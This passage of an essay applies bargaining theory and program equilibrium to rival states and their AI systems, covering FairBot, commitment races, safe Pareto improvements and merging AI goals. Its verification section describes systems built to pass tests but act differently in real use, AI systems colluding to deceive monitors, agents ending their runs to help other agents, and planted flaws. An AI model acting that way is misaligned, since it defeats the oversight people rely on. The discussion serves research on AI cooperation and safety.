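Two states that expect any attack to lead to nuclear war are near the bottom of this table, which is a reason to doubt that fast AI growth alone would make them fight. But a government that thought it could sabotage its rival's data centres without starting a wider war would place itself near the top.

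Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts of power. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. But only a change in the two states' relative power creates the problem. If both systems improve at the same rate, each state's odds of victory may hardly change. The danger is greater if a small lead tends to grow, for instance because the better system also does better AI research.

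### Giving up the sources of power

A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by limiting its own growth. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A leader in AI could similarly cap its computing power or give some to its rival. In the worked example, A would have to keep its later chance of winning below 0.8. B would need to see that A was doing so, and A would have to be unable to reverse the limit quickly.

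However, a concession can itself shift power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Giving up data centres or advanced chips would likewise weaken a state in the next negotiation. Goldstein similarly argues that an AI system that agreed to have an off-switch would lose much of its power to resist later demands.

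In a model by Fearon that Powell examines, a state can keep making concessions without war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. Bargaining can fail when one more concession causes a sudden, large shift in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. Rivals might therefore be able to close data centres a few at a time. Sharing a trained AI system is more like giving up the pass, because a working copy gives the recipient most of the system's abilities at once.

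A large advantage in striking first can also make a deal impossible to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize's value, with each side bearing half the loss. If a state's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked, no division of the prize keeps both sides from attacking. A cyberattack that could disable a rival's AI before it responded might create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to overcome.

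Even when both sides can deter an attack, doing so forever may be expensive. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell's model supports his reasoning: when states care enough about the future, at least one of them prefers war if fighting costs less than staying armed. An endless AI race could create the same pressure. It would also make a merger more attractive, because both sides could stop paying for the race, but they would have to trust the arrangement that replaced their defences.

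Leaders may also turn down a deal that would be good for their country. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction goes to war because victory would improve its chance of staying in power. Its domestic opponents would gain from peace, but they cannot credibly promise to share those gains with the faction after taking office. A government that relied on its AI programme to stay in power might refuse to merge it for the same reason.

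Fearon's theory can identify changes that make failure more likely, such as a faster shift of power, but it can't give the odds that the United States and China will fail to agree. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon uses historical cases to illustrate his theory rather than to test it. He also concedes that secrecy and the lack of a world enforcer are constant features of international politics, so they cannot explain why only some disputes lead to war.

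### Prizes that only one side can hold

Fearon finds indivisible stakes, meaning prizes that seem impossible to share, the least convincing of his three explanations, because states can usually pay the loser, add other issues to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid war among themselves. Such solutions aren't always practical, however. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two princes could in theory have taken turns as king, but politics at home would have made that unworkable.

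Tan's argument that states would race towards disaster depends on the runner-up getting almost nothing. Two rivals cannot both have a decisive lead in AI, but they could divide the income, medicines and security that came from a single system, even if only one of them controlled it. It is harder to see why the state in control would keep sharing.

Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war with probability p, the two sides could instead hold a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability p. Each side would have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the destruction. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a court case but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway.

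Suppose everyone knows that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. Instead of fighting, they could roll a ten-sided die. On nine of the numbers B surrenders, and on the tenth A leaves B alone. Each side would save $1 trillion without changing its chances. But if B wins the roll, A can still attack, and will if B is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to it. B then survives only if it wins both the roll and the war, which happens 1 percent of the time. If B refused to roll and fought at once, it would have a 10 percent chance. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it prefers to fight at once.

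A lottery can therefore replace a war only if the loser cannot fight afterwards. Paying B to surrender its 10 percent chance does not solve the problem either, because A could take the money back after gaining control.

If rival states drew lots for control of a single AI system, the loser would have to disarm or hand over its own systems while it could still refuse. If it disarmed first, it would depend entirely on the winner's promises. Drawing lots over the goals of a merged system would have the same weakness unless both sides had already lost the power to back out. A compromise between their goals would give each side part of what it wanted without leaving it to chance, but either could still try to back out.

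### Why a long future cuts both ways

Governments often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again, and a state that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. This only works if the victim survives to retaliate, so it would not help the gunslingers or restrain a state that could use a breakout to disarm its rival permanently.

Even where states can retaliate, expecting to interact for a long time can make it harder for them to reach a deal. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

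A hypothetical agreement would give one state 6 units of benefit a year and the other 4. Neither gets anything until they agree on which state gets the larger share. Either could later cheat for a one-time gain of 20 units, but cheating would end the agreement.

| | Agreement expected to last 3 years | Agreement expected to last 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| What the state with the smaller share loses by cheating | 12 | 120 |
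| What a state gains by winning the larger share | 6 | 60 |
| Longest delay worth accepting to win the larger share | 1.5 years | 15 years |

The shorter agreement is easy to negotiate, but the state with the smaller share would break it, because it would gain 20 by cheating and lose only 12. That state would keep the longer agreement, but a state that was sure its rival would eventually give in would be willing to hold out for up to 15 years.

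An agreement to create a singleton could fix each side's share permanently, so both states would have a strong reason to bargain hard. Delay would be especially dangerous if their relative power were changing. In the worked example, B can get 190 by fighting now, but if talks continue until A's chance of winning reaches 0.9, B can expect at most 50 from the later prize, so B would have reason to treat a slow negotiation as a refusal.

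## Could AI systems make promises that states cannot?

In the example of shifting power, the rising state A would gain by promising to leave B its later share, but A had no way to bind itself to keep that promise once it was stronger. If software controlled A's forces, B could in principle read the software and see what A would do later. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that players who can read one another's programs can sustain deals that would otherwise collapse.

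### Cooperation between identical programs

In Tennenholtz's setting, each player submits a computer program that chooses the player's move and can read the other player's program. The players meet only once, so neither has a reputation to protect, and nobody punishes them afterwards.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 if both limit their AI programmes and 1 if both race. Suppose both states submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, limit. Otherwise, race." The two texts match, so both states limit and get 3. If state A submits anything else, the texts don't match and state B's program races. A then gets 1 at most, so it has no reason to switch, and neither does B. This is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium among players that submit programs able to read one another's code.

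The table gives the payoffs to A and B for this copy-matching program and two simpler ones.

| | B always limits | B always races | B matches copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **A always races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A matches copies** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the ordinary game, a state that switches from limiting to racing gains a point because its rival's move stays the same. Here the rival's move changes too. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, since a state facing a program that always races can't get more than 1 point. But among these three programs, copy-matching never earns less than always racing, so a state loses nothing by submitting it instead.

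The model assumes that the program a player shows is the one that acts, and that the player can't replace it after the other side has read it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, count company bylaws and national constitutions as programs, along with the weights of an AI model (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). States therefore already have something like readable programs, but a government can reinterpret or suspend its constitution. Software would make a better promise only if it were harder to override than a constitution.

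### From matching copies to finding proofs

Copy-matching fails because of trivial differences. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs race against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one programmer used Python and the other C++. Rival states that build their systems separately would never produce identical code. They could list the programs that count as friendly, but somebody would have to write the list in advance and revise it after every update.

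A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop with a program that has a small chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise copies its opponent's behaviour. With a 5 percent chance at each stage, the chain of simulations ends after 20 stages on average. Against a state that always raced, this program would limit one time in 20, giving that state an average payoff of 1.15, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

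The method is harder to extend to more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that a program simulating two opponents starts almost two new simulations at every stage, so the number of simulations grows instead of falling to zero.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return, so no opponent can take advantage of it.

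Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both must defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question, including himself, got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. This is surprising because the sentence sounds like a harmless statement of confidence in the system. Critch uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, the system would be proving a falsehood.

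To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let P be the statement that both cooperate.

1. Anyone reading the code can see that each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. A proof of P would include a proof that each program cooperates, so it would cause both to cooperate.
3. The proof system can therefore establish that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
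5. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

This argument doesn't depend on the exact text of either program. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different languages still cooperate, even when they use different proof systems. The arrangement is also stable, because if one side replaces its FairBot with a program that defects, there is no valid proof that it will cooperate, and the remaining FairBot defects too.

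The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues examined a program with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more trusting, and a FairBot-style program defects against it while it cooperates. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally. A rival using PrudentBot would exploit a state that made its AI cooperate unconditionally in the hope of setting an example.

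FairBot as first described could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit, which implies that two such programs, even quite different ones, will cooperate if their limits are high enough. But a bounded search can still be too long to be practical. Duclaux and colleagues call the searches in their own model computationally impractical, and worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. A few pairings remain unsettled because they depend on an open problem about how long certain proofs must be. The programs were short and written for the purpose in a language designed for logical analysis.

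### Too many stable deals

Even if rivals can read each other's code perfectly, they have to choose which deal to write into their programs. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize that payoff. In the example, each state can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by racing.

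Suppose that A races half the time while B always limits, so A's average payoff is 3.5 and B's is 1.5. Both states could submit a program that carries out this unequal deal if the other state's program is identical and races otherwise. B would do worse by submitting anything else, because A's program would then race and B would get at most 1. A deal that favors B by the same amount is just as stable, and so is an equal one. Program equilibrium can therefore protect an agreement once the players have chosen it, but they still face the bargaining problem that Fearon described, in which a durable deal gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms.

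Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence that programs could settle on cooperation without anybody choosing it. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program playing a prisoner's dilemma and let the more successful kinds become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations did. This is encouraging for a game in which mutual cooperation is the obvious goal. It is much weaker evidence about two states with one prize to divide, because they do not meet thousands of times and each prefers a different good outcome.

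### When both sides commit too soon

If several deals are stable, a player can try to get the one it prefers by committing first. A rival that sees an unbreakable demand for 60 percent of a prize does best to accept the remaining 40. Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry, and writers on AI conflict call the result a commitment race.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes such a race in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. The demands total 120 percent, so they cannot both be met, and by then neither can be changed.

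This can happen even if both systems reason well. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each system can lock in a demand for 60 or 40, and conflict leaves each with 10. If both demand 40, they split the remainder equally and get 50 each. A system should then demand 60 if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is below 25 percent. If both estimate that chance at 20 percent, both demand 60 and each gets 10.

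An AI system whose program can't be changed would be unable to back out of a promise or a threat. Human negotiators, by contrast, often find an excuse to back down from rash public threats. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, letting AI systems read one another's decision procedures may make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting.

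### Why an AI system might choose not to look

An obvious remedy is to read the other side's program before committing, but *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) explains why a capable AI system might refuse. The paper starts from Tennenholtz's setting and divides the encounter between two AI systems, Alice and Bob, into two phases. In the first, each can commit to some or all of its bargaining program, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The second begins once each knows which program the other has chosen. Each program then specifies its demands and a fallback plan in case talks fail. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource they are bargaining over. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback plan, which may mean conflict.

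Tennenholtz's players submit complete programs simultaneously, whereas DiGiovanni's Alice and Bob can commit at different times and one step at a time. For example, Alice might first hand future negotiations to a successor trained to follow certain rules. Alice's and Bob's abilities can change, and they need not be able to read each other's source code. DiGiovanni also drops the assumptions that they maximise expected utility (the average payoff weighted by probability), follow a particular theory of rational choice, and predict each other correctly.

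The model still assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. It can therefore be used to test whether bargaining could fail even without broken promises or hidden strength. It also includes only two parties, so reputation plays no role, and it leaves out the choices of the people who build the systems.

DiGiovanni says it could. The two sides can count on reaching an equilibrium only if each knows what the other will do. In a follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that a bargainer may have good reason not to find out. Suppose Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. Alice can add a clause that demands more if Bob looks, because a rival that looks first is probably planning to adapt. If Bob expects such a clause, looking makes conflict less likely but leaves Bob with worse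 terms.

Suppose Bob would get 30 if it looked at Alice's program first. If it commits to demanding 50 without looking, it gets 50 if Alice's program accepts and 10 if there is a conflict. Bob expects to do better by not looking if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above 50 percent. Alice may reason the same way, and their commitments can then conflict. This danger shrinks as the outcome of conflict gets worse. If Bob lost 100 in a conflict instead of getting 10, it would need to be at least 87 percent sure of acceptance to commit without looking.

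Bob could also commit to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. But Alice could write her program to demand more from programs of that kind, so Bob has the same reason not to accommodate her.

One objection is that highly intelligent systems would reason alike and could predict each other by examining themselves. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents would fall into several groups, whose members could predict only each other. Past behaviour may not help much either, because a dispute over world power would have higher stakes than any earlier dealings, and both sides would have changed their views since then. These replies are plausible but conceptual, with no data behind them. DiGiovanni says that damaging conflict is not inevitable, and claims only that intelligence and credible commitments don't guarantee agreement. How often two national AI systems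 would fail to agree despite having both is unknown.

### Making failure less costly

Rivals that can't be sure of agreeing might still agree to make disagreement less destructive. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. They don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would have happened otherwise.

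*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and both suffer badly if both dare. Before playing, the players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" only as labels, and to let the combination of labels determine what they actually do.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
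|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic choice stays the same. In both versions, a player should dare if it thinks the chance of the other daring is below one in six. The players can therefore expect to behave as they would have before, and none of the four outcomes is worse for either of them.

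They achieve the new payoffs by committing to different actions and to payments. In this version of the game, B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never do this without an agreement. But if A chooses to dare and B chooses to swerve, then under the agreement B concedes instead and A pays B 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. If both choose to dare, they draw lots, so that they collide only 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve.

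The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could use simulated conflict. Each side bargains as it normally would, but if the talks fail, both accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another suggestion is that the designer of an AI system give its successor an additional "surrogate" goal, which the successor values slightly more than its real one. The designer hopes that an opponent will threaten the surrogate goal instead of the real one. If the opponent carries out the threat, it damages something the designer does not care about.

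The loser of a simulated war may still be able to fight a real one, which is the same weakness Powell found in lotteries. Safe Pareto improvements are a good use of the ability to commit, but they can't create that ability.

Each side also has to want the improvement. A rival might demand more once it knows that failing to agree will do little harm, much as insured drivers may take more risks. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds improvements through renegotiation, in which programs whose demands clash replace the wasteful outcome with a better one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues have shown that agents would choose a version of this under certain conditions, and that no agent would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently,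 hold particular beliefs about rivals that refuse to take part, and be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. The centre expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that people or early systems will rule them out first through hasty commitments. It has also found, anecdotally, that current models reason poorly about the subject.

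### Could real AI systems verify one another?

All of these proposals depend on one side learning what the other's system will do. Reading the code may be enough for a short, clear program, but the most capable AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of weights. An inspector could have a complete copy of these weights and still not know how the system would act in a crisis. FairBot's method requires a proof about the opponent's behaviour, and nobody knows how to produce one for such a system.

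Running tests is easier than finding proofs, but Duclaux and colleagues show when testing fails. In their model, a program receives only partial information about its opponent. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides race.

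Suppose B's inspectors run A's system through a thousand test situations and the system limits every time. A could build a twin that behaves identically in the tests but races in real use. B can't tell the two apart, so it limits in both cases, and A gets 4 from the twin instead of 3. B can do the same to A. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if a system can't distinguish the test from the real interaction. AI safety researchers already worry that models recognise when people are evaluating them.

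In experiments with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program learned about its opponent's identity. More information generally increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in evolving populations, with narrow exceptions when information was scarce. But the players knew in advance every program their opponent might be using, and a government inspecting a rival's network has no such list. This work clarifies what an inspection would have to rule out, but it doesn't measure how well anyone can inspect a real model. DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools (methods for finding out how a network works inside) only as something that AI systems might develop to make commitments verifiable.

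Even a perfect inspection covers only the system that inspectors are shown. A state could show one set of weights and run another, or keep a second system in a secret data centre. Punishing an AI system for breaking a promise may also be harder than punishing a person for breaking a contract. A person has a body and property that a court can reach, but software can be copied to places where nobody is looking. This matters most for a system that has escaped its government's control. A national AI system that needs large data centres is easier to find, and its state has territory and trade to lose.

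People who expect AI systems to strike deals reply that the two sides could train a new system together. Each would check the data and code from the beginning, so neither would have to trust a finished product from its rival. The two sides could also inspect each other's weights, though this would require far better tools than exist now. Or they could keep the weights in joint custody, so that neither could run or alter the system without the other. Joint custody would make it much harder to swap the agreed system for another. Joint training is weaker protection, because one side could plant a hidden flaw in its contribution, and the checking tools would also need checking. None of these measures would reveal a second system built in secret. Finding one would require inspectors and chip counts.

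The best reply is that a deal needs only enough verification to make it better than the alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose B detects a doctored program with probability d and then races, which leaves A with a payoff of 1. A expects 4 − 3d from cheating and 3 from honesty, so A does better by being honest if the detection rate is above one third. People have made treaties and contracts for centuries with much less insight into one another's minds.

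However, the amount of verification needed depends on how much a cheat could gain. If successful cheating were worth 40 instead of 4, because it gave A permanent dominance, B would need to detect it about 95 percent of the time. Verification that was good enough for trade or for limits on particular weapons could be far too weak for a deal to hand over all military power.

### Whose promise would it be?

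A state can use an AI system to bind itself only if the state can't override the system. If state A's leaders can retrain their system or switch it off, state B has to trust those leaders, as it would with an ordinary treaty. If they can't, B may have a promise it can rely on, but A's leaders have given up control of some of their power. They would have to be confident that the system would follow the terms as they understood them, even in situations the negotiators never considered.

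Governments would also have to consider that their systems might use the same abilities against them, which is the main concern of Duclaux and colleagues' paper. Many safety methods rely on AI systems to monitor one another, and this monitoring fails if the systems cooperate to deceive people. Duclaux and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face incident, some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, apparently against their individual interests. The incident does not show that the agents read one another's code, but they conclude that designers may need to control how much AI systems can learn about one another. Following this advice would make secret deals between AI systems less likely, but it would also make it harder for a government's own system to reach an authorised deal with a rival.

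## How would two AI systems combine their goals?

Two AI systems that could prove they would keep a promise would still have to decide what to promise. They could keep their separate goals and trade favours, or they could replace both sets of goals with one compromise. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about cooperation between AI systems since the 2000s, described the second option in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* and the discussion that followed it. Each system could adopt the compromise as its own goal in a way the other could check, or they could build a new system with the compromise as its goal and hand it their resources. Dai treats the two methods as equivalent and thinks people have nothing comparable.

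Dai's earlier message *trade or merge?* (2008) compared AI systems with companies. Two companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, because managers do not always serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems. One likely reason is that they could design the new system to pursue a compromise between their goals, whereas a merged company still has to employ people with aims of their own.

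If AI systems can merge, they may not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai raised this point against the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live alongside far more capable machines as long as the machines obeyed the law. That arrangement is safer for people if the machines need the same laws to deal with one another.

### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, and the system chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Only the comparison between options matters, so doubling every utility would not change any of the system's choices.

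Suppose that systems A and B have to choose one plan for their combined resources.

| Plan | Utility to A | Utility to B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to A's projects | 10 | 0 |
| Resources go to projects useful to both | 7 | 7 |
| Everything goes to B's projects | 0 | 10 |

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would help one side without hurting the other. All three plans in the table are Pareto-optimal, but tossing a coin between the first and the last is not, because it gives each side 5 on average and both would do better with the shared projects.

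A Pareto-optimal merged system has to trade A's utility against B's at a consistent rate. Suppose it gives up 3 units of A's utility in one decision to gain 1 for B, and gives up 3 of B's in another to gain 1 for A. Each side loses 2 overall, so both would gain if the system reversed the two decisions. The system can avoid this waste by using one exchange rate for every decision. It then maximises w × (A's utility) + (1 − w) × (B's utility), where w is the weight on A's goals. With equal weights, the shared projects score 7 and the other two plans score 5. The shared projects remain the best plan until one side's weight passes 0.7.

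*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) gives a general proof. Each possible policy is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The merged system can choose between any two policies at random, which lets it reach every point on the line between them, so the reachable points form a shape with no dents. At any point on the outer edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights on A's and B's utilities.

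The economist John Harsanyi had arrived at the same formula in 1955 while studying ethics. He assumed that a group and all its members make consistent choices about risk, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not specify what the weights should be.

### Bargaining over the weights

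Pareto optimality does not settle the weights either. As Critch points out, a system that served one party and ignored the other would be Pareto-optimal, but no two nations would agree to build it. They would have to bargain, and the result would depend partly on what each could expect if they failed to agree.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Neither side can do better by changing its units, because if A doubles all its utility numbers, the product doubles for every possible agreement and the choice stays the same. If the two sides instead maximised a sum of their utilities with fixed weights, A could double its influence by doubling its numbers.

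In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, war was worth $30 to each, and the Nash solution is an even split. If war's value to each state changes, A's share is $50 plus half the difference between war's value to A and its value to B.

| Before the talks | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side prepares | $30 | $30 | $50 | $50 |
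| A arms, raising its chance of victory to 60% | $40 | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| A prepares to fight a more destructive war | $25 | $15 | $55 | $45 |

If arming costs $5, A ends up with $55 in the second case. But if B arms too, their chances are equal again, so they split the money evenly and each is left with $45. Each side does better by arming whatever the other does, so the prospect of a merger can itself create a prisoner's dilemma.

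In the third case, A makes war worse for both sides and still gains, because B would suffer more. The Nash solution treats strength a state already had the same as harm it prepared to extort better terms. A can also bluff, and if it convinces B that war is worth $40 to A when the true figure is $30, A gets $55. Critch lists this incentive to exaggerate among the problems that negotiators of a shared system would have to solve.

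A side that dislikes risk also gets less. Suppose A and B are dividing a dollar and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every cent equally, while B's utility is the square root of its share, so B cares most about the first few cents. The Nash solution gives A two-thirds of the dollar.

### Dividing a dollar

Two sides can agree on a fair result that no choice of weights would make a merged system aim for. Suppose A and B each value every cent equally and want to split a dollar about evenly. If the merged system puts a weight of 0.51 on A's utility and 0.49 on B's, each cent adds slightly more to the weighted total when it goes to A, so the system gives A the whole dollar. If the weights are exactly equal, every division scores the same, and the system has no reason to prefer an even one.

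The two sides can fix this by drawing the weights at random. If A's weight is equally likely to be 0.51 or 0.49, each side has an even chance of getting the whole dollar and receives 50 cents on average. For a 60/40 deal, the draw would give A the larger weight 60 percent of the time. The system must draw once and keep to the result. As with the lotteries that Powell compared with war, the loser must be unable to back out.

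The problem mostly disappears if each side values an extra cent less than the one before. The table compares the first case with one where each side's utility is the square root of its share.

| Weight on A's utility | A's share if every cent counts equally | A's share if extra cents count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Nothing | 48 cents |
| 0.50 | Any share | 50 cents |
| 0.51 | The whole dollar | 52 cents |
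| 0.60 | The whole dollar | 69 cents |
| 0.80 | The whole dollar | 94 cents |

Critch suggests altering the two utility functions very slightly to produce this second kind of behaviour, which would make them slightly less accurate. Governments are probably closer to the right-hand column already, since losing everything a country has is far more than twice as bad as losing half of it. An AI system trying to get as much as possible of something, such as computing power, might be closer to the middle column.

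### When the two sides expect different things

Fixed weights are enough only if the two sides agree about how the world works. Critch gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green.

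If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. But they could tell the robot in advance to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split. A robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy. Apart from exact ties, it would ignore the colour and always give the whole cake to Alice if her weight were above two-thirds, always give it to Bob if hers were below one-third, and otherwise split it.

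Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal system serving parties with different beliefs must judge how well a plan serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift its weights towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the system observed. To do this, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to the observed event, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The same formula appears in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018).

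Suppose systems A and B start with equal weights, A gives an event a probability of 0.8, and B gives it 0.2. If the event happens, each system's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave, which yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Scaled to sum to 1, the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the event doesn't happen, they are 0.2 and 0.8. Beforehand, A sees an 80 percent chance that its weight will be 0.8 and a 20 percent chance that it will be 0.2, for an average of 0.68. B also expects an average of 0.68 for itself. Each expects its weight to rise from 0.5, so both welcome the bet, although their expectations can't both be right.

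Desai and colleagues also built a simple agent that follows this rule and watched it settle such bets in a small test environment. The rule is a theorem, so it does not depend on that experiment.

Rival states could merge their systems without first settling their disagreements about the future. If one government expected fast AI development to go smoothly and the other expected accidents, each could accept a system that gave more weight to the goals of whichever government turned out to be right. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) hope that such arrangements will make joint ownership more appealing than an arms race. They mention a security system shared by several nations as one possible use.

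The shifts can be very large. If A gives each of ten successive events a probability of 0.6 and B gives each 0.4, and all ten happen, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.98. A state could lose almost all its influence because its forecasts were slightly worse, however good its goals were. Critch and Russell warn that the deal works only if both parties are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

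The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If B's intelligence services have seen something that A's have not, A should want to learn it before betting. Critch suggests that A could trade some of its weight for the information.

### Can real AI systems add up their goals?

These results assume that each system has a utility function that somebody can write down. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a system might act as if it had such a function while encoding it in a neural network, in a form that is hard to make explicit. Dai replied that nobody would need to write it down. The two sides could isolate the part of each network that rates outcomes, then build a system to maximise a weighted average of the ratings. But Dai accepted that they would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights, because a rating of 7 from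 one network could mean something different from a 7 from the other.

This reply fails if a network's goals are mixed up with everything else it has learned. Dai answered that some systems would have cleanly separable goals and would outcompete the others because they could merge. That could happen in a long competition among many designs, provided the systems with separable goals were nearly as capable as the rest. Dai's answer is less useful to two governments deciding what to do with the systems they already own.

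A merger might not require separable goals. The two sides could pool their data and computing power and train a successor on decisions that both found acceptable. Developers already combine some models by averaging their weights, but this usually works only when the models were trained from the same earlier model, and it does not weigh the goals in an agreed ratio. A rough compromise could still be better than conflict, but AI systems would then have less of an advantage over people, who also make rough compromises and raise successors to respect them.

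Hanson found it implausible that AI systems would be vastly better at coordination, because coordination depends on many things besides values, and even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. For instance, two rescue teams that both want to save as many people as possible may search the same building if they can't share what they know.

Dai answered that most real-world coordination costs do come from differences in values. In large companies, for example, staff shirk and engage in internal politics, and monitoring them is expensive. The companies can't enforce an agreement among all staff to stop. Dai added that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has produced and will look for ones that cooperate well, because cooperation is a competitive advantage.

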